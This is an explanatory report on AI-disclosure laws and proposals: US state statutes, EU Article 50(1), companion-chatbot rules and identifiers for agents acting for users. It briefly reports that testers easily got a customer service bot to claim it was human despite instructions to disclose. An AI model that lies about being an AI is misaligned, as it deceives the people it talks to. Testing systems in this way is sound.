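# Whether requiring AI agents to disclose that they are AI protects people

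## What is AI disclosure meant to protect people from?

AI disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an artificial intelligence (AI) system rather than a human. The European Union, California and a growing number of other US states now require it. Their rules apply to chatbots, which converse in text or speech, and to AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, such as calling, negotiating, booking or buying, with little step-by-step direction. This is a form of mandated disclosure, in which regulation obliges one party to give information to another and leaves the decision to the recipient, as with ingredient lists and loan terms.

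The proposal to require disclosure predates today's chatbots. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law in two parts. Designers should not build an autonomous system that people are likely to mistake for one with a human in the loop, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The name refers to the red flag that a person once had to carry ahead of a motor car. Walsh's first example was the self-driving car, which might carry distinctive plates as learner drivers' cars do. The *Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Response to Scotland's AI Strategy* (2020) recounts how Google's Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned businesses to make reservations, mimicked the tics of human speech and gave the people who answered the impression that they were talking to a human. In *AI Regulation*, an opening statement to a US Senate hearing in 2023,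 the computer scientist Stuart Russell listed first among several measures "an absolute right to know" whether one is dealing with a person or a machine.

### Three encounters

What a disclosure can do for someone depends on who set the agent to work and who is at the other end.

People often deal with a company's AI agent, for example when they phone an insurer or open a shop's help chat. They know which company they have contacted, but may not know whether a human is answering. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that on a customer support line the interaction happens entirely by voice. There is no screen for a label, and people can no longer rely on a robotic tone or an odd phrase to recognise an AI.

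A person may also instruct their own agent. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta's assistant Muse now phones restaurants, insurers and cable companies for paying US subscribers, much as Google's Gemini does for owners of some Pixel phones. These users know they are using an AI, and their worry is what it does in their name. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that the terms of Grok Bot, a rival service, keep subscribers legally responsible for its calls, including for compliance with recording and robocall laws.

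In the remaining encounter, someone else's agent contacts a person, such as the restaurant worker who answers Muse's call. Agents are starting to call private individuals too. Grok Bot already phones people who have consented to its calls, and Keverenge adds that Google is exploring ways for Gemini to call a user's friends and family. The person who answers may not know who is behind the call.

A single call can involve more than one of these encounters. The subscriber instructs Muse, and the restaurant worker gets a call from a stranger's agent. If the restaurant also uses an AI system to answer the phone, no human is on the call to hear a spoken notice.

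An agent's principal is the person or company on whose behalf it acts. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The definition of deployer excludes purely personal use, so someone who has an agent book a family dinner is its principal but not its deployer.

An AI agent can also disclose different things: that it is an AI (identity disclosure), which person or company it is acting for (principal disclosure), and what it has been instructed to achieve (intent disclosure). A persuasion experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), illustrates the difference between identity and intent disclosure. One group of participants saw a banner saying that they were chatting with an AI chatbot, while another group's banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change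 your opinion".

In an invented case, a seller's AI agent phones Ana, who is 71 and did not ask for the call, and offers her a 12-month home-repair plan for 1,200 euros. The seller is the agent's principal and deployer, and another firm may well be its provider.

### The harms

The most immediate harm is deception about who is speaking. If the agent has a convincing voice and doesn't say it is an AI, Ana will probably take it for a saleswoman. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular individuals, notes that people in everyday, low-attention exchanges believe by default that others are who they claim to be. Close friends of the imitated person could still detect the study's system by small oddities in its language, but Ana has no such familiarity with a stranger selling repair plans. Gausen and colleagues also list the risk that someone who mistakes an AI for a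 human will disclose sensitive information they would otherwise have kept private.

Manipulation is a different wrong, and an agent can commit it without hiding that it is an AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. An agent that invents a deadline or plays on Ana's fear of a burst pipe is manipulating her in this sense, whether or not she knows it is an AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that many ethicists also think manipulation undermines consent. If they are right, Ana's "yes" at the end of such a call would be weaker consent than it seems.

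Another harm is a bad purchase. Ana may pay 1,200 euros for cover she already has, or for repairs that would have cost her 300. The harm comes from the contract, and a human seller using the same script could have caused it.

Wrong advice can do more harm than a poor purchase. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are a non-binding explanation of the disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act. They single out financial advice, insurance, legal assistance, health advice and complaints handling as settings where the risk of misleading users is higher. The danger is that a person acts on a confident answer without checking it.

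Emotional dependence arises mainly with companion chatbots, which companies design to maintain a human-like relationship with the user. The European Commission names attachment and dependency among the reasons for repeatedly reminding users of such products that they are talking to an AI. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika have hundreds of millions of users, according to Gausen and colleagues. Many of these users have chosen the illusion and would rather not have it interrupted, so deception is seldom the problem.

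Fraud is the gravest of these harms for many victims. Criminals have cloned the voices of family members and demanded ransom for fake kidnappings. People who get these calls have no reason to suspect AI, and the callers benefit from hiding it.

Undisclosed AI also harms people who never talk to one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted on the blog Crooked Timber (2023), warned that "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online undermine the trust on which society depends. Gausen and colleagues write that if any call or message might come from a hidden AI, people become suspicious by default, which is tiring. Honest human callers, such as a plumber phoning a customer, then face that suspicion too.

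Dennett's argument also raises a problem for disclosure. He thought the inclination to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person was "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". The evidence on voices supports this, since synthetic speech gives listeners a stronger sense of a person than text does, even when they know it is artificial. A notice can correct what Ana believes about the caller without changing much of her reaction to a warm voice. This matters a good deal for manipulation and dependence, which work largely through that reaction.

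### Why require disclosure?

The EU's official reasons for requiring disclosure start from Recital 132 of the AI Act. (A recital is one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles of an EU law.) The recital, reproduced in full on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132* page, cites "specific risks of impersonation or deception" and calls for special attention to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The European Commission interprets it as aiming to help people make informed decisions about what an AI system produces, avoid relying on the system too much, and calibrate their trust in it. Elsewhere in its guidelines, the Commission lists broader risks, including manipulation at scale, fraud, misinformation and harm to democratic processes.

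These aims may be harder to meet with a short notice than they appear. Calibrated trust matches how often a source is right, and people learn little about that from the word "AI". Suppose that an insurer's AI agent answers 98 questions in 100 correctly and its human staff answer 90. (Both numbers are invented.) A customer who trusts the agent's answer less after learning that it came from an AI is now worse calibrated than before. Disclosure may also fail to prevent overreliance, because people can rely too heavily on a system they know is an AI. An informed decision about the repair plan depends mostly on the price and the cover.

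Another argument is that we owe people the truth about whom they are talking to, even if knowing it would not have changed what they did. Immanuel Kant held in 1797 that a lie is wrong even when it harms no particular person. Sunstein similarly distinguishes the objection that manipulation may leave people worse off from the objection that it fails to respect their autonomy and affronts their dignity. The second objection applies even if the victim ends up better off. An EU expert group took up the idea in its ethics guidelines. Under these guidelines, as tcworld's *Documenting trustworthy AI* summarises them, AI systems must not represent themselves as human, and users have a right to know that they are interacting with AI.

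This argument is most persuasive against an agent that claims to be human when someone asks. Silence is harder to judge, because nobody thinks that a caller owes Ana every fact about themselves. A defender of the right to know therefore has to explain why being an AI is a special fact. The best answer is probably that people take it for granted that a caller is human. Ana does not wonder whether the voice belongs to a person, and a seller who profits from that assumption is using her trust against her. The argument also doesn't apply to a user who asks a chatbot to play a human character, because that user has consented and is not deceived. Even *Turing's Red Flag* allows that some mistaken identities might do good.

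### How a notice could prevent a harm

Whether disclosure protects people is a narrower question than whether it is right. Disclosure protects a person only if it reduces a particular harm to them. For that to happen, the agent's operator must comply with the rule, and the person must notice the disclosure, learn something new from it, and act differently in a way that averts harm. Only people who pass one step reach the next, so the share of people protected is the product of the shares who pass each step among those who reach it.

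The example below uses invented numbers for two versions of 1,000 sales calls made by AI agents. Among the people who notice the disclosure, 40% had thought the caller was human in one version, compared with only 2% in the other.

| Link in the chain | Share who pass | People left if 40% had thought the caller human | People left if 2% had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The operator complies | 90% | 900 | 900 |
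| The person notices | 95% | 855 | 855 |
| The person learns something new | 40% or 2% | 342 | 17 |
| The person acts differently | 25% | 86 | 4 |
| The act averts a harm | 50% | 43 | 2 |

With 40%, the calculation is 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 42.75, or about 43 people helped. With 2% instead, the result is 2.1. The lower figure is more realistic for someone who opens a chatbot on purpose, since most chatbot users already know what they are talking to. The higher figure could fit an unexpected phone call with a convincing voice.

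The links that regulators can most easily inspect have the least room for improvement. If every operator complied and every listener noticed, the number of people helped per 1,000 would rise only from 43 to 50, or from 2 to between 2 and 3 in the 2% version. If instead half of those who learned something acted on it, rather than a quarter, the 43 would double. The number of people who learn something new also limits how many can be helped. In the 2% version, improving later links cannot raise the number helped above 17 in 1,000.

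According to the argument from respect, the notice succeeds whenever it corrects a false belief. By that measure, the same table shows that it succeeds for 342 people rather than 43. People can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the rule is a success.

The sum treats the 100 calls without a notice as ordinary calls, although the operators who break the rule may be the ones most likely to cheat. It also ignores what people may lose by acting on a notice. Of the 86 people who act differently, 43 avert no harm, and some of them may have hung up on an offer that would have served them well. The sum also misses benefits that don't depend on the listener's decision, because a rule can change what companies do before they call anyone. A seller that has to announce its AI may use human staff instead. Gausen and colleagues make a related point about AI models that truthfully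 answer the question "are you human?". A fraudster who uses one must either risk the question or work to suppress the answer.

Suppose the agent tells Ana at the start of the call, "This is an AI assistant", and she hears it and is surprised. She might hang up, or ask for the offer in writing and find that her home insurance already covers most of it. She might just as easily think the assistant sounds pleasant and agree to the plan. The seller would then have complied and Ana would have known she was talking to an AI, but she would still have lost 1,200 euros if the plan was a poor one.

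## Who must say that it is an AI under current law?

California's BOT Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), has been in force since July 2019. It makes using a bot to communicate online with someone in California unlawful only if the person using the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity, and does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote.

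The double requirement excludes many cases. Suppose a shop gives its sales bot a human name and photograph because customers buy more from people, and everything the bot says about the goods is true. The shop intends to mislead customers about what they are talking to, but not about the content of the conversation, so it has probably not broken the Act. Even when a seller intends both deceptions, the law firm DLA Piper points out in *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) that this intent may often be hard to prove.

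Under the BOT Act, a person who discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. A seller could therefore label its bot, lie about the product and still have a complete defence to a claim under the Act. The label would not be a defence under ordinary consumer law, because the Act leaves duties under other laws in place.

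The ban applies regardless of the website's size. The Act defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but it uses the term only to exempt those platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, from any duty. *AB 410 (Wilson)*, a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bot as an account "on an online platform" in its summary of existing law, but those words do not appear in the Act's definition of a bot.

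The word "online" limits the Act more seriously. The Act defines a bot as an automated online account, and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app, which does not easily fit an ordinary phone call. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also summarises a separate California rule for automatic dialling devices. Under that rule, a natural human voice must first give the business's name, address and phone number, ask whether the person consents to hear a prerecorded message, and tell them if the message uses an artificial voice. It is unclear how this applies to an AI agent that plays no recording and composes each sentence during the call.

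### The California bill that failed

AB 410, which Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have removed most of the BOT Act's limits. The last amended text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have applied regardless of the user's intent or the subject of the conversation. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if the person asked, and did not try to mislead them about being a bot.

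The bill also redefined a bot as an automated account or application that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being". This definition would have covered a fluent chatbot, whatever its owner intended, but not a crude menu of buttons. The bill exempted bots already subject to a more prescriptive disclosure law. An early version put the duties on the bot itself, but the committee's amendments moved them to the person using it and added civil penalties of $1,000 per violation.

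The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the change to advances in AI. In 2018 the main worry was that bots would deceive people in commerce and politics, but generative AI had since made human-like conversation possible in almost any setting. One of the committee's examples was a customer service bot from the company Bland AI, tested in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but testers easily got it to claim that it was human. A rule that requires only an opening notice would not necessarily cover such a false claim.

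The committee also conceded that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot". It hoped that notices from honest operators would teach people, especially older adults, how common bots are and so make them more careful in general. Unlike in the worked example above, the person protected this way need not be the one who hears the notice. This kind of protection is also harder to test. Someone who hears many honest notices might become more alert to AI callers, or might conclude that a caller who gives no notice must be human.

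The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2025), and it went no further. The BOT Act's intent test therefore remained in place.

### Maine, New Jersey and Utah

The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit using an AI chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. The law took effect in September 2025, according to Fox Rothschild's *When it comes to AI transparency is key* (2025).

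This test is much easier to apply to the shop with the human name and photograph. The shop's motives don't matter, and neither does the truth of what its bot says about the goods. DLA Piper adds that plaintiffs don't have to prove that the bot actually misled or injured anyone. But a bot that no reasonable consumer would take for a person needs no notice. The provision doesn't specify when the notice must be given, although giving it after the sale would defeat its purpose.

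New Jersey's rule covers less but is stricter about timing. According to DLA Piper's summary, it applies only to people who use a bot in selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, and they must disclose the bot clearly and conspicuously at the start of the interaction.

In Utah, a seller using generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it when the consumer asks, unless the seller has already clearly done so. Members of state-regulated professions who use generative AI in high-risk interactions with people receiving their services must disclose it prominently at the start.

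A duty to answer when asked puts almost no burden on honest sellers, doesn't interrupt customers who already know or don't care, and forbids the most plainly wrongful conduct, which is lying in reply to a direct question. But people only ask whether a voice is human if they have some suspicion, so the rule gives the least help to those who are most completely fooled.

Sellers in states without a special statute are still bound by the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main US federal consumer protection statute, which forbids deceptive commercial practices. DLA Piper reads it as requiring disclosure when a chatbot's presence is both unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. State consumer protection laws work in the same way. These two conditions closely match the links about learning something new and acting differently in the chain above, so the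 general standard requires disclosure where it has a chance of helping. But a seller has to judge which cases those are, and a regulator has to prove it afterwards. A flat rule such as New Jersey's avoids both problems but produces many notices from which people learn nothing new.

### Companion chatbots

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

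All 12 laws require the provider to tell users clearly and conspicuously that they are communicating with an AI system. Legislators were worried about what long, intimate conversations might do to people, especially children, much more than about commerce. The laws therefore also require a protocol for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help, and most limit what a companion may do with a minor.

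Most of the laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". That phrase alone would include an airline's help chat, but every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or for other narrow functions, such as a limited feature of a video game. A customer service bot will therefore usually have no duty under these laws, even if it sounds human, and any duty to disclose would come from general rules like Maine's.

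Some states require the notice only at the start of a conversation, while others require repeated or persistent notices during long ones. New York requires an opening notice, which need not appear more than once a day, and a reminder at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California also requires a reminder every three hours, but only for users the operator knows to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. Some newer laws require reminders for minors every hour.

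An hourly rule can produce several more reminders than a three-hour rule. If a 15-year-old talks to an AI companion without a pause from 4:00 to 8:30 p.m., a three-hour rule produces one reminder after the opening notice, at 7:00, while an hourly rule produces four. If the conversation lasts only two hours, the three-hour rule produces no reminder, and the hourly rule produces one at 5:00 and perhaps another as the conversation ends.

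Most of the laws apply their stricter rules for minors when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia go further and require providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, although Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that the user will reach features that can generate sexual content. Elsewhere, a child who enters a false birth date and gives no other sign of their age may get the adult version of the notice.

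Washington requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly representing itself as human to any user, a prohibition that several other states apply only to minors. Tobey and colleagues call this the furthest-reaching of the disclosure provisions. It matters for companion chatbots because their conversations are long, and a notice at the start cannot prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human days later.

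Several states also prohibit providers from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado's law extends this to other licensed occupations, including dietitians and attorneys. At least eight further state laws deal only with mental health chatbots. A separate prohibition makes sense because people who know they are talking to an AI can still wrongly believe it is qualified to treat them.

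### The EU's Article 50(1)

The European Union has a single rule for all of these settings. Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers customer service bots, companions, voice assistants and humanoid robots. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market get no grace period, because the only one in Article 50 is for marking AI-generated content.

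The European Commission's non-binding guidelines provide most of the detail. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the text but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may disagree with the guidelines.

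Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, who must design and develop the system so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The duty covers providers of free and open-source systems, and providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. If someone uses an agent to book a family dinner by phone, that person is not a deployer, but the company that provides the agent must still build in the disclosure, so the restaurant worker who answers should hear it.

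If the provider has the duty, one design decision can cover every customer of a product. A problem arises if a deployer undoes that decision. According to the European Commission, the provider must ensure that people receive the information throughout the system's life, but only for the system as the provider placed it on the market. A company that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

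The law is less clear about a deployer that leaves the system unchanged but instructs it to call itself Maria and avoid the subject of AI. Article 50(1) places no duty on that deployer, but the Commission expects providers to ensure disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature or seems likely to be confused about it. A provider may therefore have to build an agent that discloses that it is an AI even when the deployer would prefer that it didn't.

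#### Which systems must disclose?

The European Commission sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system must be an AI system. Out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies are not.
- Its provider must intend it to interact, which means a two-way exchange of information or actions. A spam filter doesn't qualify, and neither does an automated translation tool.
- The interaction must be direct. If an employee uses an AI tool to help write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee.
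- The other party must be a natural person. Exchanges between two machines fall outside the rule if the output is not meant to reach a human.

Companies will probably argue most about whether their AI interacts with people directly. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review must not be used to avoid disclosure. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI-generated ones need a notice unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them as the main person in the conversation. If an insurer's AI drafts 400 emails a day and one employee can look at any of them before they go out, that employee would have little more than a minute for each, which makes a proper review hard to believe.

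The rule covers AI agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while carrying out a task. The Commission also expects them to name the person they are acting for.

#### What counts as notice?

People must receive the notice no later than their first interaction with the system, in a clear and distinguishable form that meets accessibility requirements. The Act does not require a particular technique. A chatbot can open with a sentence saying that it is an AI, an agent can label its emails at the top, and a voice system can say so at the start of the call. If children may use the system, the notice must be simple enough for them to understand.

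The European Commission says that a line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is a watermark that only software can detect. A distinctive tone at the start of a phone call may help people with poor sight recognise an AI, but it cannot replace the spoken statement. The Commission also rejects a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI", because customers can't tell from it which of the site's conversations are with a machine. It rejects "This system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots) because the phrase names a technology without explaining what it means for the user.

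The word "assistant" alone is also insufficient. This will affect many existing products, since "Hi, I'm Sam, your virtual assistant" has long been a standard greeting. Some human assistants work remotely, so the word leaves customers to guess and lets a company hint at AI without admitting it.

The Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases, but that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier ones. Besides companions and the advice services mentioned earlier, its examples of riskier cases include systems that deal with children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and conversations in which users may be in emotional distress. It also wants notices to remain proportionate to avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message that is always there. Unlike New York's legislature, it sets no interval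 for reminders, so providers must find the right frequency themselves with little guidance.

#### The exception for obvious cases

A provider need not give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI. This standard comes from the "average consumer" test in EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is reasonably likely to use the system, including people outside the intended audience, and then considers how much an average member of that group would notice in the circumstances.

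The European Commission says the exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left" that a person is interacting with an AI. It argues that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, and that recognition is getting harder as systems write and speak like people. A provider cannot rely on the exception if its system is open to the general public and that public includes children, elderly people or others to whom it is less obvious that the system is an AI.

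The remaining exempt systems are mostly specialist tools or systems with restricted access. The Commission's examples include coding assistants available only to professional developers, internal tools for trained staff, and diagnostic systems for trained health professionals. A home appliance whose built-in AI only helps to operate it also qualifies. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game qualify if it is clear to every user that no other human can be taking part. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify, nor does a help chat whose replies customers might mistake for a human's.

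A general-purpose chatbot will therefore normally need a notice, even if few people learn anything from it, as in the 2% version of the invented figures above. The Commission has in effect decided that informing those few people justifies showing the notice to everyone. That seems reasonable for a single notice, which takes almost no time to read. It becomes harder to defend as more services display the same notice and people stop reading it.

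Two other exceptions are less likely to affect consumers. A system that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, need not disclose that it is AI, but a police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so researchers can test whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one without first telling them which is which.

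A system that complies with Article 50(1) can still be unlawful for other reasons. The Commission notes that the Act may still prohibit a system that discloses it is an AI, and that traders must still meet their duties under consumer law. For example, someone who subscribes to an AI coaching service may have a right to be told before signing that the coach is an AI, even if that will be obvious once the sessions begin.

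### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to notify users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI or on what the Act calls high-impact AI. The duty is to users, and a person who answers a call from someone else's agent may not count as one. The EU's wording, "natural persons", avoids this gap. China's rules on deep synthesis, its term for technologies that generate or alter text, sound and images, have applied since January 2023. They require a conspicuous label on services that simulate human conversation or human voices where these could confuse or mislead the public. This is closer to Maine's approach, because the duty depends on the risk that people will be misled.

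### The rules side by side

The table compares the US and EU rules, with AB 410 included to show how far California's bill would have moved the law.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What triggers it | When notice is due | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act | Person using the bot | Intent to mislead about identity, in order to deceive about content, for a sale or a vote | Not specified | Online only; no duty on platforms' service providers |
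| California AB 410 (not enacted) | Person using the bot | A bot that a reasonable person could believe is human | At first communication, and when asked | Online only; bots under a more prescriptive disclosure law |
| Maine | Person using the chatbot in trade | Use that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human | Not specified | Bots that would not mislead a reasonable consumer |
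| New Jersey | Person using the bot | Sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate | At the start | Other kinds of trade |
| Utah (sellers) | Seller using generative AI | The consumer asks | On request | Seller has already disclosed clearly |
| Utah (regulated professions) | The professional | High-risk interaction with someone receiving services | At the start | Other interactions |
| 12 state companion chatbot laws | Provider or operator | Continuing, human-like conversation; broader in five states | At the start in some states, with repeated or persistent notice in others | Business and narrow-purpose bots, except in Hawaii |
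| EU Article 50(1) | Provider | Direct interaction with a natural person | By the first interaction, with reminders in riskier settings | Obvious cases; authorised criminal investigation |

These differences would determine what Ana hears when the seller's agent phones about the 1,200-euro repair plan. In the EU, the agent's provider must design it to say at the start of the call that it is an AI. The agent may also need to remind her later in the call, because it phones members of the public, some of them elderly, and sells something close to insurance.

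In Maine, the seller would also have to tell her that the caller is an AI, since a convincing voice could easily mislead a reasonable consumer. In New Jersey, the duty to tell her would depend on whether a repair plan counts as merchandise. In Utah, the seller would have to tell her only if she asked. The companion chatbot laws would not apply in any of the 12 states, because an agent that calls once to sell a repair plan is not a companion.

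California's BOT Act would probably not apply to the call, because it did not take place online. If the same agent had approached Ana through a website's chat window, a court would still have to find that the seller hid the AI to deceive her about the plan. A seller that described the plan accurately but let her keep believing she was talking to a woman would not violate the Act.

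## How should an agent acting for someone else identify itself?

Almost all of these rules require an agent to disclose only that it is an AI. Ana would learn that a machine is calling, but not which firm would take her 1,200 euros. Leaving out the firm's name hardly matters in a shop's own chat window, but it matters a great deal when an agent contacts someone on another person's behalf.

Suppose a clinic receptionist answers the phone and hears, "I'm an AI assistant, and I'd like to move an appointment." The receptionist still doesn't know whose appointment it is, whether the agent may accept a slot that costs extra, or whom to contact if it moves the wrong one. A caller who said only that they were human would be just as unhelpful. The receptionist can ask on the phone, but by email each missing detail requires another message and perhaps another day, and a busy clinic may guess instead.

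### What the European Commission expects

The European Commission devotes one paragraph of its guidelines to AI agents, asking that people be told both that an agent is AI and whom it acts for. It has in mind agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or conclude contracts, and buy things. The Commission reasons that people need to know where a message comes from, that someone has delegated authority to the agent, and who is accountable for the consequences.

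Requiring an agent to say whom it acts for has a weaker legal basis than requiring it to say that it is an AI, because Article 50(1) mentions only the second. A provider whose agent never names its principal would be ignoring the guidelines, but a court could still find that the provider had complied with the Act.

The Commission also says nothing about the limits of the agent's authority. An agent that introduces itself as an AI calling for Tomas Berg complies with the guidelines, but the receptionist still can't tell whether the agent may accept a private appointment for 90 euros.

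Providers often can't know in advance when an agent will meet a person. An agent looking for a cheaper electricity contract might fill in a web form, chat with a supplier's bot, or write to an address that an employee reads. When a provider can't reliably tell, the Commission wants it to build and instruct the agent to say it is an AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This includes people who represent a company, so a receptionist should get the same notice as a private individual. The simplest way to comply is probably to put a notice on every outgoing message, which is easy to do in an email.

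Agents should also disclose themselves to their own users, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. This makes more sense when the agent relies on the output of other AI systems, a case the Commission adds, than in ordinary use, where it seems redundant because users already know they have an agent. If Tomas's agent reports that another AI has confirmed his clinic appointment for Friday at ten, he may want to check before he takes the day off work. The Commission also mentions "awareness and control over the actions of AI agents" as a reason for periodic reminders. A reminder gives a user control only if it states what is about to happen. At the payment step, Tomas can refuse if the agent writes "I am about to pay 90 euros for a private appointment", but a reminder that he is using an AI doesn't help him decide.

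### Private users and exchanges between machines

The AI Act's exemption for purely personal use does not remove the provider's disclosure duty. However, the provider can only build in the words "I am an AI calling for" and must rely on the user to supply the name. If the user signs up under a false name or tells the agent not to give the name, Article 50 offers no remedy against the user.

It is easier to build in disclosure that an agent is AI than disclosure of whom it is working for. Gausen and colleagues propose training models to acknowledge that they are AI whenever someone asks, so that the behaviour persists however a company deploys the model. Training can't teach a model whom it will work for, because that isn't known until the model is used.

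The exemption matters more directly for cloned voices, because deployers must normally disclose deep fakes but private users need not. If Tomas's agent phones the clinic in a copy of his own voice, he probably has no duty to label it, and the receptionist must rely entirely on whatever disclosure the provider built in. People who assemble their own agents may not have a commercial provider, and suppliers of free and open-source components that are not themselves AI systems have no duties under Article 50. It is unclear whether a hobbyist who combines such components for private use becomes a provider.

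Article 50(1) does not cover exchanges between machines if their output is not meant to reach a person. Tomas's agent and an AI that answers the clinic's phone may therefore arrange the appointment without either having to say it is an AI. But the result does affect Tomas and whoever treats him, and the guidelines leave it arguable whether that brings the exchange back under the rule. A shop's web server is not a natural person either, so an agent that fills in an order form has no clear duty under Article 50(1) to tell the shop that it is an agent.

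### Identifiers and signed requests

Software can read an agent's identifier even when no person is present to receive a notice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that developers and deployers would attach to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases. The simplest would show only that an agent was involved. A unique identifier could link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer, and only certain parties would be able to see it.

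*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, just as each Boeing 747 has its own identity as well as a model name. Many agents can run on one model, so a clinic that learns a caller runs on Claude still doesn't know whose agent it is. Chan thinks IDs are most warranted when AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people, which covers most of what consumer agents do for their users.

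Such an ID could also carry certifications or a system card, a document describing the system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that IDs could become part of existing duties to inform people about AI. Many of the benefits would come after something had gone wrong, when investigators could use an ID to trace the incident and a platform could stop one harmful agent without shutting out the rest.

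An ID is useful only if the recipient can look it up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, such as patient numbers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. If a global identifier maps to a local one, the agent's home system can confirm to someone outside the organisation that the agent exists.

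On the web, an agent could identify itself in each request it sends. Browsers already do this with the User-Agent header, a short line of text that names the browser. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes similar headers for the agent's name and version, the user it represents and its intent, plus a token that links it to the user's existing account. The user can appear as "anonymous", so a newspaper could see that a paying subscriber had sent the agent without learning which subscriber.

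Any program can write any name in a header, however, so these proposals need a way to detect forgeries. Digital signatures provide one:

1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. The operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature over parts of each request.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts or signed them with a different key.

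The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published this method as RFC 9421, and its Web Bot Auth group is working on applying it to bots and agents.

A valid signature proves which operator sent the request, provided nobody has stolen the key. Proving who the user is, or that the user agreed to a purchase, would take a separate credential. The European Commission suggests that the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, and a proposed version for businesses, could hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity and authorisations. It expects agents to identify themselves verifiably only "to the extent feasible", and a receptionist with an ordinary phone can't check a digital credential during a call.

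*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. A permanent ID would also let shops and clinics link their records on the same person. An ID that changed with each task would reduce that risk but make repeated abuse harder to trace.

### What deployed agents do

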